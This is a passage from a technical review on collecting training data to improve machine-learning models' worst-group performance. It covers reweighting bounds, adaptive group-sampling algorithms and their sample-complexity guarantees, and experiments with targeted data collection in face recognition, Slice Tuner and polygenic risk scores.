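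It can therefore be better to upweight a small group only part of the way. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) works this out for a linear regression in which the groups differ only in their intercepts. Weights that match the target population minimize bias, and weights that leave the training mixture unchanged minimize variance. With finite data the best choice lies between them. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) derives a more general bound on the excess loss from giving the minority a total weight $\lambda$ when its share of the target population is $\pi$:

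$$A\,(\lambda-\pi)^2 \;+\; B\,\frac{\lambda^2}{n_{\min}} \;+\; B\,\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_{\text{maj}}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\text{maj}}$ are the numbers of minority and majority examples, and the bias constant $A$ and variance constant $B$ depend on the problem. When $n_{\min}$ is small, a large $\lambda$ increases the variance sharply through the first fraction. New minority examples increase $n_{\min}$, so the developer can move closer to the target weights with less added variance.

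Rolf and colleagues also simulated using their formula to plan data collection. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, then drew a new training set in the proportions it predicted would be best for the worse-off genre. On average, this gave a lower worst-group loss than sampling the genres equally or in proportion to their population shares, and average loss was no higher. But the recommendations were unstable, with the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranging from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples.

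The formula also assumes that extra data from one group never hurts the others, which is not always true. The skin-lesion images came from several studies, and the largest contained only benign cases. Removing its 7,401 images from a training set of 16,965 raised AUC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### When other groups' data can substitute

New examples from a rare group are most valuable when the rest of the data cannot take their place. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, measure this with the overlap $\tau$ between the two groups' inputs, which is 0 if the groups never produce the same inputs and 1 if their distributions are identical. They assume that the relation between input and label is the same in both groups and changes only gradually from one input to the next. They prove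 that, in the worst case, the excess error of any algorithm on a balanced test is at least

$$\frac{1}{200\,\big((2-\tau)\,n_{\min}+\tau\, n_{\text{maj}}\big)^{1/3}}$$

With an overlap of 0.1, each new minority example adds 1.9 to the sum in brackets, 19 times the 0.1 that each new majority example adds. With no overlap, even unlimited majority data leaves the bound unchanged. The bound holds for every algorithm, including group DRO, so better weights cannot improve on it.

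This is a worst-case result, and real groups often share structure that a model can exploit. Published results compiled by Chatterji and colleagues show that the value of extra majority data varies by dataset. On CelebA, discarding 97% of the training data to balance the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%, close to the 86.9% of the best method they list, so the extra majority photographs had contributed little. On MultiNLI, balancing by discarding gave 68.9%, against 78.0% for the best method, so the majority examples were useful. In their own test on photographs of cats and dogs, adding only images of the rarer animal raised accuracy by about six points.

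The relevant similarity may be in the model's internal representation. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on data with different shares of each group, again with a fixed total. On chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin images, a model fine-tuned without images from one of the source collections was almost 10% less accurate on that collection.

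Neither a group's rarity in the pretraining data nor the model's poor initial performance on it reliably predicted which groups would benefit. Patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the X-ray pretraining data, yet increasing their share of the fine-tuning data did not reduce loss. This is a problem for any strategy that collects more data from whichever group the model currently performs worst on.

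A better predictor was the distance between the groups in the pretrained model's representation, comparing only examples with the same label. Alloula and colleagues prove a bound for retraining only the final layer. If the two groups' representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most $2\varepsilon$ plus the change in overall accuracy. Distance also correlated with sensitivity to the mix when they retrained the whole network. When they added a penalty that brought the groups closer together, this sensitivity fell, though it was small to begin with.

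They then applied the measure to two large radiology models. Imaging characteristics, such as the angle of the X-ray, separated the groups more than age, ethnicity or gender did. As predicted, balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised mean group accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. Developers can compute the separation before collecting any data, so it is an easy first check. It is less clear how well it helps them decide what data to add, because the experiments only redistributed a fixed number of examples.

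## Methods and guarantees for choosing which group to sample next

When Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples to plan a whole collection in advance, the recommended share for each group varied widely from one pilot to the next. A developer can instead choose which group to sample next after each batch. Theorists have designed rules for this choice and proved how many examples these rules need. Their results strongly suggest that targeting can save data, but they depend on conditions that real collections often don't meet.

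### Drawing from the group with the highest loss

The simplest rule comes from *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. The developer starts with any model and a comparison set, which is a fixed sample of labelled examples from every group. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It measures the current model's average loss on each group's part of the comparison set.
2. It draws one new labelled example from the group with the highest loss.
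3. It takes one gradient step, a small change to the parameters that lowers the loss on the new example.

After $T$ repetitions it returns the average of all the parameter values along the way, not the last ones.

The guarantee holds for convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression. On average over the random draws, the worst-group loss of the returned model exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group loss by at most

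$$\frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R$$

Here $W$ is the farthest the parameters can move from their starting point, and $L$ is the limit on how steep the loss can be. With high probability, every group's loss measured on the comparison set is within $R$ of its true loss.

Halving the first term takes four times as many new examples. If $WL$ is 1, the term is 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. New training examples don't change $R$, which depends on the size of the smallest group's comparison set. If a rare group has only twenty comparison examples, the guarantee stays weak no matter how many training examples are added, so some of the budget has to go to comparison examples.

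The proof relies on drawing each new example from the group with the highest loss at that moment, so the average loss on the new examples is close to the average worst-group loss of the successive models. For convex losses, gradient steps keep this average within $WL/\sqrt{T}$ of the best single model's average loss on the same examples. Those examples form a mixture of the groups, and no model's expected loss on a mixture exceeds its loss on its worst group. The average worst-group loss of the successive models is therefore almost as low as the worst-group loss of the best single model.

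The researchers also give a faster algorithm, whose excess loss falls in proportion to $1/T$. It is a form of reweighting, because it goes through all the stored data at every step and shifts weight between groups. They note that it has no natural sampling-based version.

Their experiments drew from existing datasets. One used 101,766 hospital records of diabetes patients to predict whether a patient would be readmitted. The sampling rule lowered both loss and error for the two oldest age groups compared with standard training. On two smaller datasets, the worst group's loss fell while the losses of other groups typically rose. The rule can take nearly every sample from a very hard group, so the researchers suggest sometimes drawing from the whole population instead, with a probability that the developer sets.

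### Why a greedy rule needs exploration

A greedy rule, which always samples from the group with the highest measured loss, works only if the measurements are reliable. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, the developer starts without a comparison set, and each request brings two examples from the chosen group, one for training and one for measuring the loss. Under the greedy rule, a group whose first few examples happen to look easy may go unsampled for a long time, leaving the mistaken estimate uncorrected.

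The researchers demonstrated this with two artificial groups, one easier to classify than the other. The best training set drew about 23% of its data from the easier group. Over 100 trials of 1,000 rounds each, the greedy rule often settled on a wrong mixture, while rules that forced exploration approached the right one. Their criticism concerns a 2020 draft of *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*. The later version avoids part of the problem by assuming a comparison set from the start.

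Their remedy borrows from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler gives machines with few plays the benefit of the doubt. The sampling rule likewise ranks each group by the highest loss that the data make plausible. In its practical form, this upper confidence bound is

$$U_g = \hat{L}_g + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $\hat{L}_g$ is the measured loss on group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of draws from it so far and $c_0$ is a tuned constant. The version with a full proof also allows for error in the fitted model.

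Suppose group A has a measured loss of 0.30 after 400 draws, group B has 0.25 after 16, and $c_0$ is 0.5. The bounds are 0.325 for A and 0.375 for B, so the rule samples B even though its measured loss is lower. If B's loss is still 0.25 after 100 draws, its bound falls to 0.30 and the rule returns to A. Regardless of the bounds, the rule next samples any group with fewer than $t^{\xi}$ draws by round $t$, where $\xi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\xi$ at one half, each group gets at least about 100 draws by round 10,000.

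Playing one slot machine does not change the others, but sampling more examples from one group moves the shared decision boundary and can raise another group's loss. This complicates the proof and means that too much exploration does harm. A simpler rule picks a group at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and greedily otherwise. In the artificial example, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 gave the easier group at least 25% of the draws in the long run, above its ideal share of 23%, so the excess loss could never reach zero.

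With the confidence bound, the excess worst-group loss after $n$ draws falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for common model classes. The researchers prove that no sampling rule can improve on this rate in general. They compare two mirror-image problems, one where group A is slightly harder and one where group B is. When the difference in difficulty is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, $n$ examples are too few to tell reliably which problem the developer faces. Any rule will then sometimes choose the wrong mixture, with excess loss of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

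They also compared the rules on real data, simulating requests by drawing from existing datasets. The table gives the final worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Confidence bound | Greedy | Equal numbers per group | Natural proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces, grouped by ethnicity) | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST (pairs of garments) | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
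| CIFAR-10 (pairs of objects or animals) | 74.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Adult (income, grouped by race and sex) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
| German (credit risk, grouped by sex) | 72.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

On the three image datasets, the confidence-bound rule beat equal sampling by about two to four points. The largest gain came on FashionMNIST, where the researchers had built easy and hard groups. There the rule took most of its samples from the groups that required telling T-shirts from shirts and pullovers from coats. On the German data, the differences were far smaller than the variation between trials. The greedy rule usually did almost as well as the confidence-bound rule, so its failure in the artificial example seems to matter little on these datasets, although its results varied more from trial to trial on the faces.

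On the Adult data, all the rules ended near the highest accuracy that logistic regression can reach on white men, even when trained on them alone. The adaptive rules reached this limit with fewer examples but could not exceed it, and they kept sampling white men after doing so had stopped helping. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that each group's best model does better on that group than on any other. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* argues that this assumption often fails in practice.

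To handle this situation, the researchers added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still rising. In a second artificial example, one group's accuracy soon reached its limit while the other's could still improve. The term left worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four points.

### The saving from adaptive sampling

Neither of these analyses shows how many examples adaptive sampling saves when there are many groups. Multi-distribution learning addresses this question by treating each of $k$ groups as a separate source of examples. The goal is to find one predictor whose worst-group error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that a class of models allows. The complexity of the class is measured by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, $d$ is 3.

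The number of examples needed depends on whether some model in the class is right on every group. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the known rates are:

| Labels | Numbers fixed in advance | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly learnable | $dk/\varepsilon$ | $(d+k)/\varepsilon$ |
| Noisy | $dk/\varepsilon^2$ | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ |

With $d = 100$ and $k = 20$, a plan fixed in advance takes 2,000 units and adaptive sampling takes 120. A unit is $1/\varepsilon$ examples if the labels are perfectly learnable (top row) and $1/\varepsilon^2$ if they are noisy (bottom row). For a tolerance of 5%, the fixed plan therefore takes 40,000 examples with perfectly learnable labels and 800,000 with noisy ones, while adaptive sampling takes 2,400 and 48,000.

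Adaptive sampling saves examples because learning a model takes many more examples than checking one. If sample sizes are fixed in advance, any group could turn out to be the hard one, so each group needs enough examples to learn a model from scratch, about 100 units. An adaptive learner uses about 100 units to fit a model to a mixture of the groups, and about one unit per group to check where the model fails. The next mixture contains more examples from the groups where it failed.

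The rate for noisy labels was an open problem until *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gave an algorithm whose rate matches the known lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The algorithm updates the group weights as group DRO does, but in every round it fits the best model to the current mixture instead of taking one small step. Earlier algorithms of this kind drew a new training set in every round. This one keeps all its old training examples and adds more only when some group's weight has at least doubled from the level for which it last collected data. It still draws a small new sample in every round to measure the losses.

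These formulas describe how the need for data grows, not how many examples to collect in practice. In the example with 100 and 20 and a tolerance of 5%, the constants in Zhang and colleagues' algorithm would require about 28 trillion training examples. Theorists choose such constants to make a proof work, with little concern for their size, and a practical version would use far smaller ones but lose the guarantee. The comparison is also between worst cases, so a fixed plan may need far fewer examples than the formula suggests if the groups are about equally hard or one model suits them all.

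Another drawback of adaptive sampling is that the predictor it produces may be randomized. The algorithm for noisy labels returns a large collection of models and picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical loan applicants could get different answers. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* criticizes another method for this kind of randomness, which can be a problem when decisions strongly affect people. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any algorithm that avoids the randomness by returning one fixed model from the original class needs on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples on some problem, which cancels the saving in examples from adaptive sampling.

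When the labels are perfectly learnable, a majority vote over several models is enough. The vote gives every applicant a definite answer, but the combined model may lie outside the original class. When the loss is convex, a model with averaged parameters has a loss no higher than the average loss of the models being averaged, so the algorithm with gradient steps can return a single model.

### How many rounds of collection

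Adaptive sampling also causes delay. The simplest rule chooses a group, waits for one example and then chooses again. If each request took a day, 10,000 requests would take 27 years. In practice, people collect data in rounds, choosing each batch of requests before seeing any of its results, so it matters how many rounds it takes to get most of the saving.

Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, show that a few are enough when the labels are perfectly learnable. Their algorithm is a version of boosting, which combines several imperfect models into a better one. It starts with equal weights on the groups and, in each round, does the following:

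1. It trains a model on a sample from the weighted mixture of groups.
2. It tests the model on a small sample from every group.
3. It raises the weights of the groups where the model's error was too high and lowers the others.

The final predictor is a majority vote of the models from all rounds. With $r$ rounds it needs about $(dk^{2/r} + k)/\varepsilon$ examples, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A more elaborate form of boosting needs about $(d\sqrt{k} + k)/\varepsilon$ examples in exactly three rounds. For $d = 100$ and $k = 20$, that is $467/\varepsilon$ examples, compared with $2{,}000/\varepsilon$ for a single round. About $\log k$ rounds are enough to reach the fully adaptive rate. With only 20 groups, $\log k$ is three or four, so the formulas give little basis for distinguishing three rounds from full adaptivity. The difference is larger with hundreds of groups.

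Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid needing extra examples when it has too few rounds. A simplified version of their construction has 100 groups, and data from one group gives no information about the others. One group needs 1,000 examples to learn, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need 10 each, but the learner is not told which is which.

With three rounds, the learner can draw 10 examples from every group, then 100 from each of the 11 groups it has not yet learned, and finally 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it can draw 100 from every group and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000, or 10 from every group and then 1,000 from each of the remaining 11, for a total of 12,000. With one round, it has to draw 1,000 from every group, or 100,000 in all. In this example, adding a second round saves up to 89,000 examples,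 and adding a third saves at least another 7,900.

For noisy labels, the earlier algorithms with the best known sample size needed a number of rounds that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, which is 400 for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 5%. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this to about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds for $k$ groups, or between four and five for 20 groups, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They do not know whether this is the minimum, but they show that reaching a number of rounds that grows more slowly than any power of $k$ would require a different kind of algorithm.

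The number of examples available per step can also vary, as when a hospital's experts can label more scans in some weeks than in others. Earlier group DRO algorithms used either one example from every group at each step or one example in total. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows any number in between. Its algorithm picks one group with probability equal to the group's current weight and uses an example from that group to update the model. It draws the remaining examples from other groups chosen at random, then uses the losses on all the examples to update the group weights.

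For convex losses and $m$ groups, the method needs about $m\log(m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples regardless of how many it uses per step, so querying ten groups at a time cuts the number of steps to about a tenth without changing the number of examples. The experiments support this. Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on online comments in 16 groups and compared their method with one that processes a single example per step. Their method used slightly more examples to bring the worst group's loss down to 0.68 (69,330 against 61,350) but fewer to reach the stricter target of 0.64 (101,840 against 120,000). It was 8 to 11 times faster throughout. The method therefore saves time but offers little to a developer whose main concern is the cost of data.

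### Choosing examples within a group

All these methods choose a group and accept whatever example they get from it. With active learning, a developer could also choose which individual examples to label within each group. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning*, study this combination and find that a standard active learning method fails in this setting.

The standard method is to keep a set of candidate models and label only the points where they disagree. This is enough to rank the models on a single population, because two models make the same mistakes wherever they give the same answer. But when there are several groups, the developer needs to know a model's total error on each one to find the group on which it does worst. In the following example from Rittler and Chaudhuri, two models disagree on half of each group.

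| Model and group | Error where they disagree | Error where they agree | Error on whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, group 1 | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Model A, group 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 41.7% |
| Model B, group 1 | 34% | 0% | 17% |
| Model B, group 2 | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Model A looks slightly better than model B when they are compared only where they disagree, with a worst error of 33.3% against 34%. Model B is much better over the whole groups, with a worst error of 25% against 41.7%. Both models do badly on the part of group 2 where they agree, and the standard method never collects labels there.

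Rittler and Chaudhuri solve this by also labelling a modest sample where the models agree. Since all the remaining candidates give the same answers there, one estimate of the error serves for every one of them, and its cost does not depend on $d$. Without logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed for $k$ groups is about

$$k\,\theta^2 d\left(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 1\right) + \frac{k}{\varepsilon^2}$$

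Here $\nu$ is the lowest worst-group error that any model in the class can reach. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ is small when models with similar accuracy disagree on few inputs.

Whether this beats choosing groups alone depends heavily on $\nu$. With $d = 100$, $k = 20$, $\theta = 2$ and a tolerance of 1%, choosing groups alone takes about 1.2 million labels. Choosing examples as well takes about 208,000 if $\nu$ is close to zero, about 1 million if it is 10%, and 3.4 million if it is 20%. Including the logarithmic factors would make the comparison even less favourable to choosing examples. The method therefore helps least when a group is hard because its labels are noisy, which is a common reason for a group to be the worst.

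In the hardest setting, some groups have few labels or none. *Semi-supervised Group DRO* (Awasthi, Kale and Pensia, 2024) presents algorithms that use unlabelled examples from such groups. Their guarantee depends on how similar the groups are and how well the best model for each group performs. It has to depend on similarity because unlabelled examples can show how often two models disagree on a group, but not which of them is right.

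Rittler and Chaudhuri use unlabelled examples in a related way, but still collect some labels in every group. They train a separate model for each group by active learning, use it to label a large new sample from that group, and fit one shared model to all of these artificial labels. The shared model's worst-group error is at most about three times the lowest possible. If the lowest possible error is 1%, this gives a good bound of about 3%, but if it is 20%, the bound is about 60%, which is of little use.

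### Requests that real collections cannot fill

The theorems assume that the list of groups is given. If a group is not on the list, the methods never sample from it specifically, however poorly the model performs on it. A developer who lists every combination of age, sex and ethnicity is less likely to miss a group, but the number of groups $k$ multiplies with each added attribute, and every extra group needs its own comparison examples.

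The guarantees also assume that each request returns a random member of the group, independent of earlier draws. A clinic that recruits patients over eighty will mostly get those well enough to travel. The model may then do well on these patients, but the guarantee does not cover the rest. When a hospital has used up its own records, as Tan, Shen and Chen describe, it may have no more patients from the group to sample.

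Every example counts the same in these results, although examples from a rare group can be much harder to find. Where finding people costs more than labelling their records, keeping the data of everyone screened may be better than keeping only the rare group's.

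## Experiments that collect from named groups

The sampling rules described so far assume that every request to a group returns a new labelled example. Experimenters can meet this assumption by using an existing dataset with group labels. They train a model on part of the data, add held-back examples from a chosen group, retrain the model, and measure its performance on every group again. If they add the same number of examples each time, differences in the results come from the choice of group or from chance variation between training runs.

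### Adding one racial group to another

When audits found high error rates on darker-skinned faces, several companies collected more varied training data. *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023) isolated the effect of adding such data on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system declares a match if the two lists are similar enough.

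They measured performance by AUC, which here is the chance that a random pair of photographs of the same person scores as more similar than a random pair of photographs of different people. Accuracy, by contrast, depends on the developer's threshold for a match, and the best threshold changed as the training set grew.

Each run began with people from a single racial group. The researchers then added people in steps, either from the same group or from one other group, and trained a new network from scratch at every step. For example, a run might start with 200 African-American people and add 50 East Asian people at a time. They repeated this with three network designs and three datasets, each divided into four racial groups.

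| Dataset | People per group | Photographs per person | Source of the group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUPT | 5,000 | 18 | Nationality and an automated classifier |
| VMER | 400 | 108 | Human annotators |
| BFW | 180 | 25 | Automated classifiers |

The main results are curves of AUC against the number of people added. Hong and colleagues report which curve rises fastest but give few figures for how much AUC improves, so the experiment is more useful for ranking the options than for measuring the benefit.

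With every dataset and network, the group that started with the lowest AUC improved most when the researchers added its own data. In BUPT this was the African group, and adding African faces also narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. Adding Caucasian faces widened the gap, even when the initial training set contained none, because the Caucasian group already had the highest AUC and improved further.

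In these runs, AUC rose for all four groups whichever group's data the researchers added, so the gap widened only because the best group improved faster than the others.

Adding examples from the group missing from the training data was not always the best way to help that group. In VMER, each group benefited most from adding its own faces. In BUPT, however, African or Caucasian faces helped the Asian and Indian groups more than Asian or Indian faces did. One suspected cause was that faces fill more of the frame in many of the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for this, and they leave it unexplained.

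An earlier experiment on BUPT measured the same effect. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) kept the training set at 5,000 people, varied its racial mix, and found that a balanced set did not give the highest accuracy on the worst group. With 1,250 people from each group, accuracy was 70.4% on average and 67.0% on the worst group. With 5,000 people from the African group alone, it was 71.1% on average and 69.7% on the worst group, and the gap between the best and worst groups fell from 8.9 to 3.5 points.

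In VMER and BFW, Hong and colleagues compared adding a fixed number of people from the tested group with adding the same number from another group. The advantage of the group's own data was also smaller when the starting set already included many people from that group. Commercial systems may train on far larger collections (one company reports 30 billion images), and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the advantage would remain at that size.

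The researchers acknowledge that starting from a single racial group is artificial. Few developers would train a face recognition system that way. The first examples from a missing group also probably help more than the same number would if the group already made up a tenth of the data. Each run adds people from only one group, so the experiment doesn't include the mixed batch that random collection would bring.

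### Buying according to each group's learning curve

A developer also needs to know how many examples to buy from each group. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, built a system that works this out from learning curves, which describe how a group's loss falls as its number of examples grows. Their curve has the form $b\,n^{-a}$, a simpler relative of Rolf and colleagues' formula, without an error floor or a separate term for data from other groups. The system repeats four steps:

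1. It trains the model on random subsets of the current data, taking the same fraction of every group, and measures the loss on each group.
2. It fits a curve to each group's results, giving more weight to the larger subsets because their losses are less noisy.
3. It calculates how many examples to buy from each group with the remaining budget.
4. It buys some or all of them, then returns to the first step if any budget is left.

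For step 3, let $n_i$ be the current size of group $i$, $d_i$ the number of examples to buy, $c_i$ the price of each and $B$ the budget. The predicted loss after the purchase is $L_i = b_i(n_i+d_i)^{-a_i}$, and $A$ is the current average loss. The system solves

$$\min_{d}\; \sum_i L_i \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{L_i}{A}-1\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i d_i = B$$

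The first sum rewards any reduction in loss. The second adds a penalty for groups whose loss is above average, and the developer sets the penalty's strength with $\lambda$. The problem is convex, so standard software finds the best purchase quickly.

$\lambda$ can determine which group receives the data. Suppose two groups have 400 examples each, and new examples cost the same for both. Group A has a loss of 0.8 and a flat curve ($a = 0.1$), while group B has a loss of 0.5 and a steep curve ($a = 0.4$). One more example lowers the loss by about 0.0002 in group A and 0.0005 in group B. With $\lambda = 0$, the system starts by buying for group B, although B has the lower loss. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty makes an example from either group about equally valuable, and with $\lambda = 10$ an example from group A is worth more than six times as much as one from group B.

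Collecting data in several rounds matters because data from one group can change another group's learning curve. Tae and Whang showed this on UTKFace, a set of face photographs they divided into eight groups by race and sex. They began with 50 White men and 300 people from each other group, then added only White men. Losses rose for most other groups and fell for White women. Hong and colleagues saw no such harm, probably because their task was different. The UTKFace model predicted a person's race, so each added White man also made "White" a more common label in the training data.

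To limit such effects, the system restricts how much the ratio between the largest and smallest group can change in a round. This clearly helped on Mixed-MNIST, a mixture of garment and digit images, with a budget of 6,000 images. Collecting all the images under the first plan lowered the average loss but raised the worst group's loss from about 1.0 to 1.4, as the reported average and largest deviation imply. Collecting them in five rounds lowered the worst group's loss to about 0.6. One group received no new images under the single plan but 1,225 over the five rounds.

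Tae and Whang compared the system with two simple rules: collecting equal numbers of examples from every group, and collecting until all groups are the same size. In the table, the groups start at equal sizes, so the two rules are equivalent. "Deviation" is the average difference between a group's loss and the overall loss.

| Dataset | Loss before | Loss, equal purchases | Loss, Slice Tuner | Deviation before | Deviation, equal purchases | Deviation, Slice Tuner |
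|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (garments) | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Mixed-MNIST (garments and digits) | 0.301 | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

More data accounted for most of the reduction in average loss on the two MNIST datasets, and choosing the groups carefully added a little. On Mixed-MNIST, the simple rules still needed 15% to 100% more budget to match Slice Tuner's loss. The deviations improved more than the average loss did.

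In a smaller test, Tae and Whang started with only 30 images of each garment and bought 500 more. The reported figures imply that the worst garment's loss fell from about 1.38 to 1.29 when they bought equal numbers of each garment, and to 1.13 when they used Slice Tuner. Curves fitted to so few images are unreliable, but these were evidently good enough to show which garments needed more data.

For the other datasets, Tae and Whang simulated buying data by releasing examples they had held back. For UTKFace, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, four cents for each new face found on the web. They requested faces of a particular race and sex, then removed duplicates and obvious mistakes. Workers took an average of 68 seconds to find a picture of a Black man and 105 seconds to find one of an Indian woman, so Tae and Whang set the price of pictures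 of Indian women about 50% higher in their calculation.

This is the most realistic test of Slice Tuner, and it produced some of the smallest gains. The reported margins of error for Slice Tuner and equal purchases overlap for both loss and deviation, so the test is weak evidence that the learning curves helped with data from a new source.

Tae and Whang did not test purchases in the data's original proportions because they expected these to do worse than either simple rule. That expectation can be wrong. In a hiring example in *Data Acquisition for Improving Model Fairness Using Reinforcement Learning*, Hasan and Pradhan (2024) added 20% more training data, with equal numbers of men and women. The gap between the sexes in the rate of favourable decisions fell from 35 to 22 points, but random purchases worked just as well. The example is weak evidence about worst-group accuracy because the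 measure counts favourable decisions, not correct ones. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) reports that over-sampling under-represented groups can increase a classifier's bias against them.

### Choosing a goal for the budget

The best way to spend a budget depends on what the developer wants from it. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, make this choice explicit. If $M_k$ is the model's performance on group $k$ and $n_k$ the number of examples from it, the developer picks weights $a_k$ for how much each group matters and solves

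$$\max_{n}\; \sum_k a_k M_k(n_1,\dots,n_K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k \le B$$

A model's performance on one group can depend on data from every group. A developer can raise the weight of a group that earlier work neglected, even if the model already does well on it.

The illustration is an imaginary model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000. An image from country 3 costs 2, and an image from any other country costs 1. A country's score is the square root of its effective number of images, where each image from another country counts as 0.3 of an image. Country 2's own images count as only half an image each toward its score.

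| Plan | Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 18.8 | 16.7 |
| In proportion to area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 18.4 | 16.7 |
| Always buy for the lowest-scoring country | Enough to equalise the scores | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Best for the average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 21.4 | 17.3 |

The plan that maximizes the average score raises it by 14% over buying equal numbers of images from each country, although it buys none from countries 2 and 3. Country 2 even scores slightly higher than it does with 200 images of its own. Avoiding the expensive images from country 3 leaves enough money for 1,000 images in total instead of 800, and some of what the model learns from those images carries over to other countries.

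Cai and colleagues use the example to object that the rule from *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, which always samples from the worst-off group, doesn't account for how quickly each group improves. That is a good objection if the aim is a high average, but a developer who cares about the worst group would still prefer the rule because it achieves the highest minimum in the table, 18.8 against 17.3.

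In practice the developer doesn't know the learning curves beforehand. Cai and colleagues propose an adaptive strategy that needs only a local estimate of each curve's slope. At each step it buys a batch from the group with the largest estimated weighted gain per unit of cost. They prove that this finds the best allocation when the curves flatten steadily and data from one group do not change how quickly other groups' data help. In numerical tests with two to ten groups, the strategy also came close to the best allocation when the second condition did not hold.

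They tried the strategy on polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. People of European ancestry make up 78% of participants in the studies used to build these scores, while people of African ancestry make up 2%. The researchers simulated genomes for 200,000 people of each ancestry and a hypothetical disease that affects 5% of them. They trained a separate model for each group and measured the average benefit of treating everyone whose predicted risk exceeded 5%.

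The strategy started with 500 pairs from each group, each pairing a person with the disease and a person without it, then chose which group to collect from next in batches of 100. It estimated each slope from its last five measurements, with some randomness to allow for noise. When the weights matched the groups' shares of the US population, the strategy achieved a higher benefit than sampling in those proportions, both overall and for the African-ancestry group.

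The simulation also shows that putting the worst-off group first can mean giving up larger gains for another group. Cai and colleagues deliberately chose genetic variants that made prediction easier for the African-ancestry group, the reverse of the usual pattern in real scores. Going from 500 to 5,000 pairs raised the benefit from 1.69 to 2.31 for that group, but only from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European-ancestry group. Under the worst-first rule, all the new data therefore came from European genomes. By the end, each additional pair did almost nothing for the European-ancestry group, while the African-ancestry group missed much larger gains.

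No allocation could have closed the gap, because the European-ancestry group's best result was still far below the other group's starting point. The strategy's gains are all simulated and depend on curves the researchers chose, so they don't show how much money the strategy would save in a real genetic study.

### Differences within a group

All these calculations treat the examples in a group as interchangeable. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, tested this assumption on the 28,000 people in BUPT. They trained a classifier to predict each photograph's ethnic label and used its confidence as a score for how typical the person was of the labelled group. They then kept only the most typical half, the least typical half or a random half of one group's 7,000 people, and trained a new face recognition network each time. Each column in the table gives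 accuracy on the group that lost people.

| People kept from the group | African | Indian | Asian | Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,000 | 93.4% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| Random half | 91.9% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Least typical half | 90.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 95.7% |
| Most typical half | 92.8% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 95.8% |

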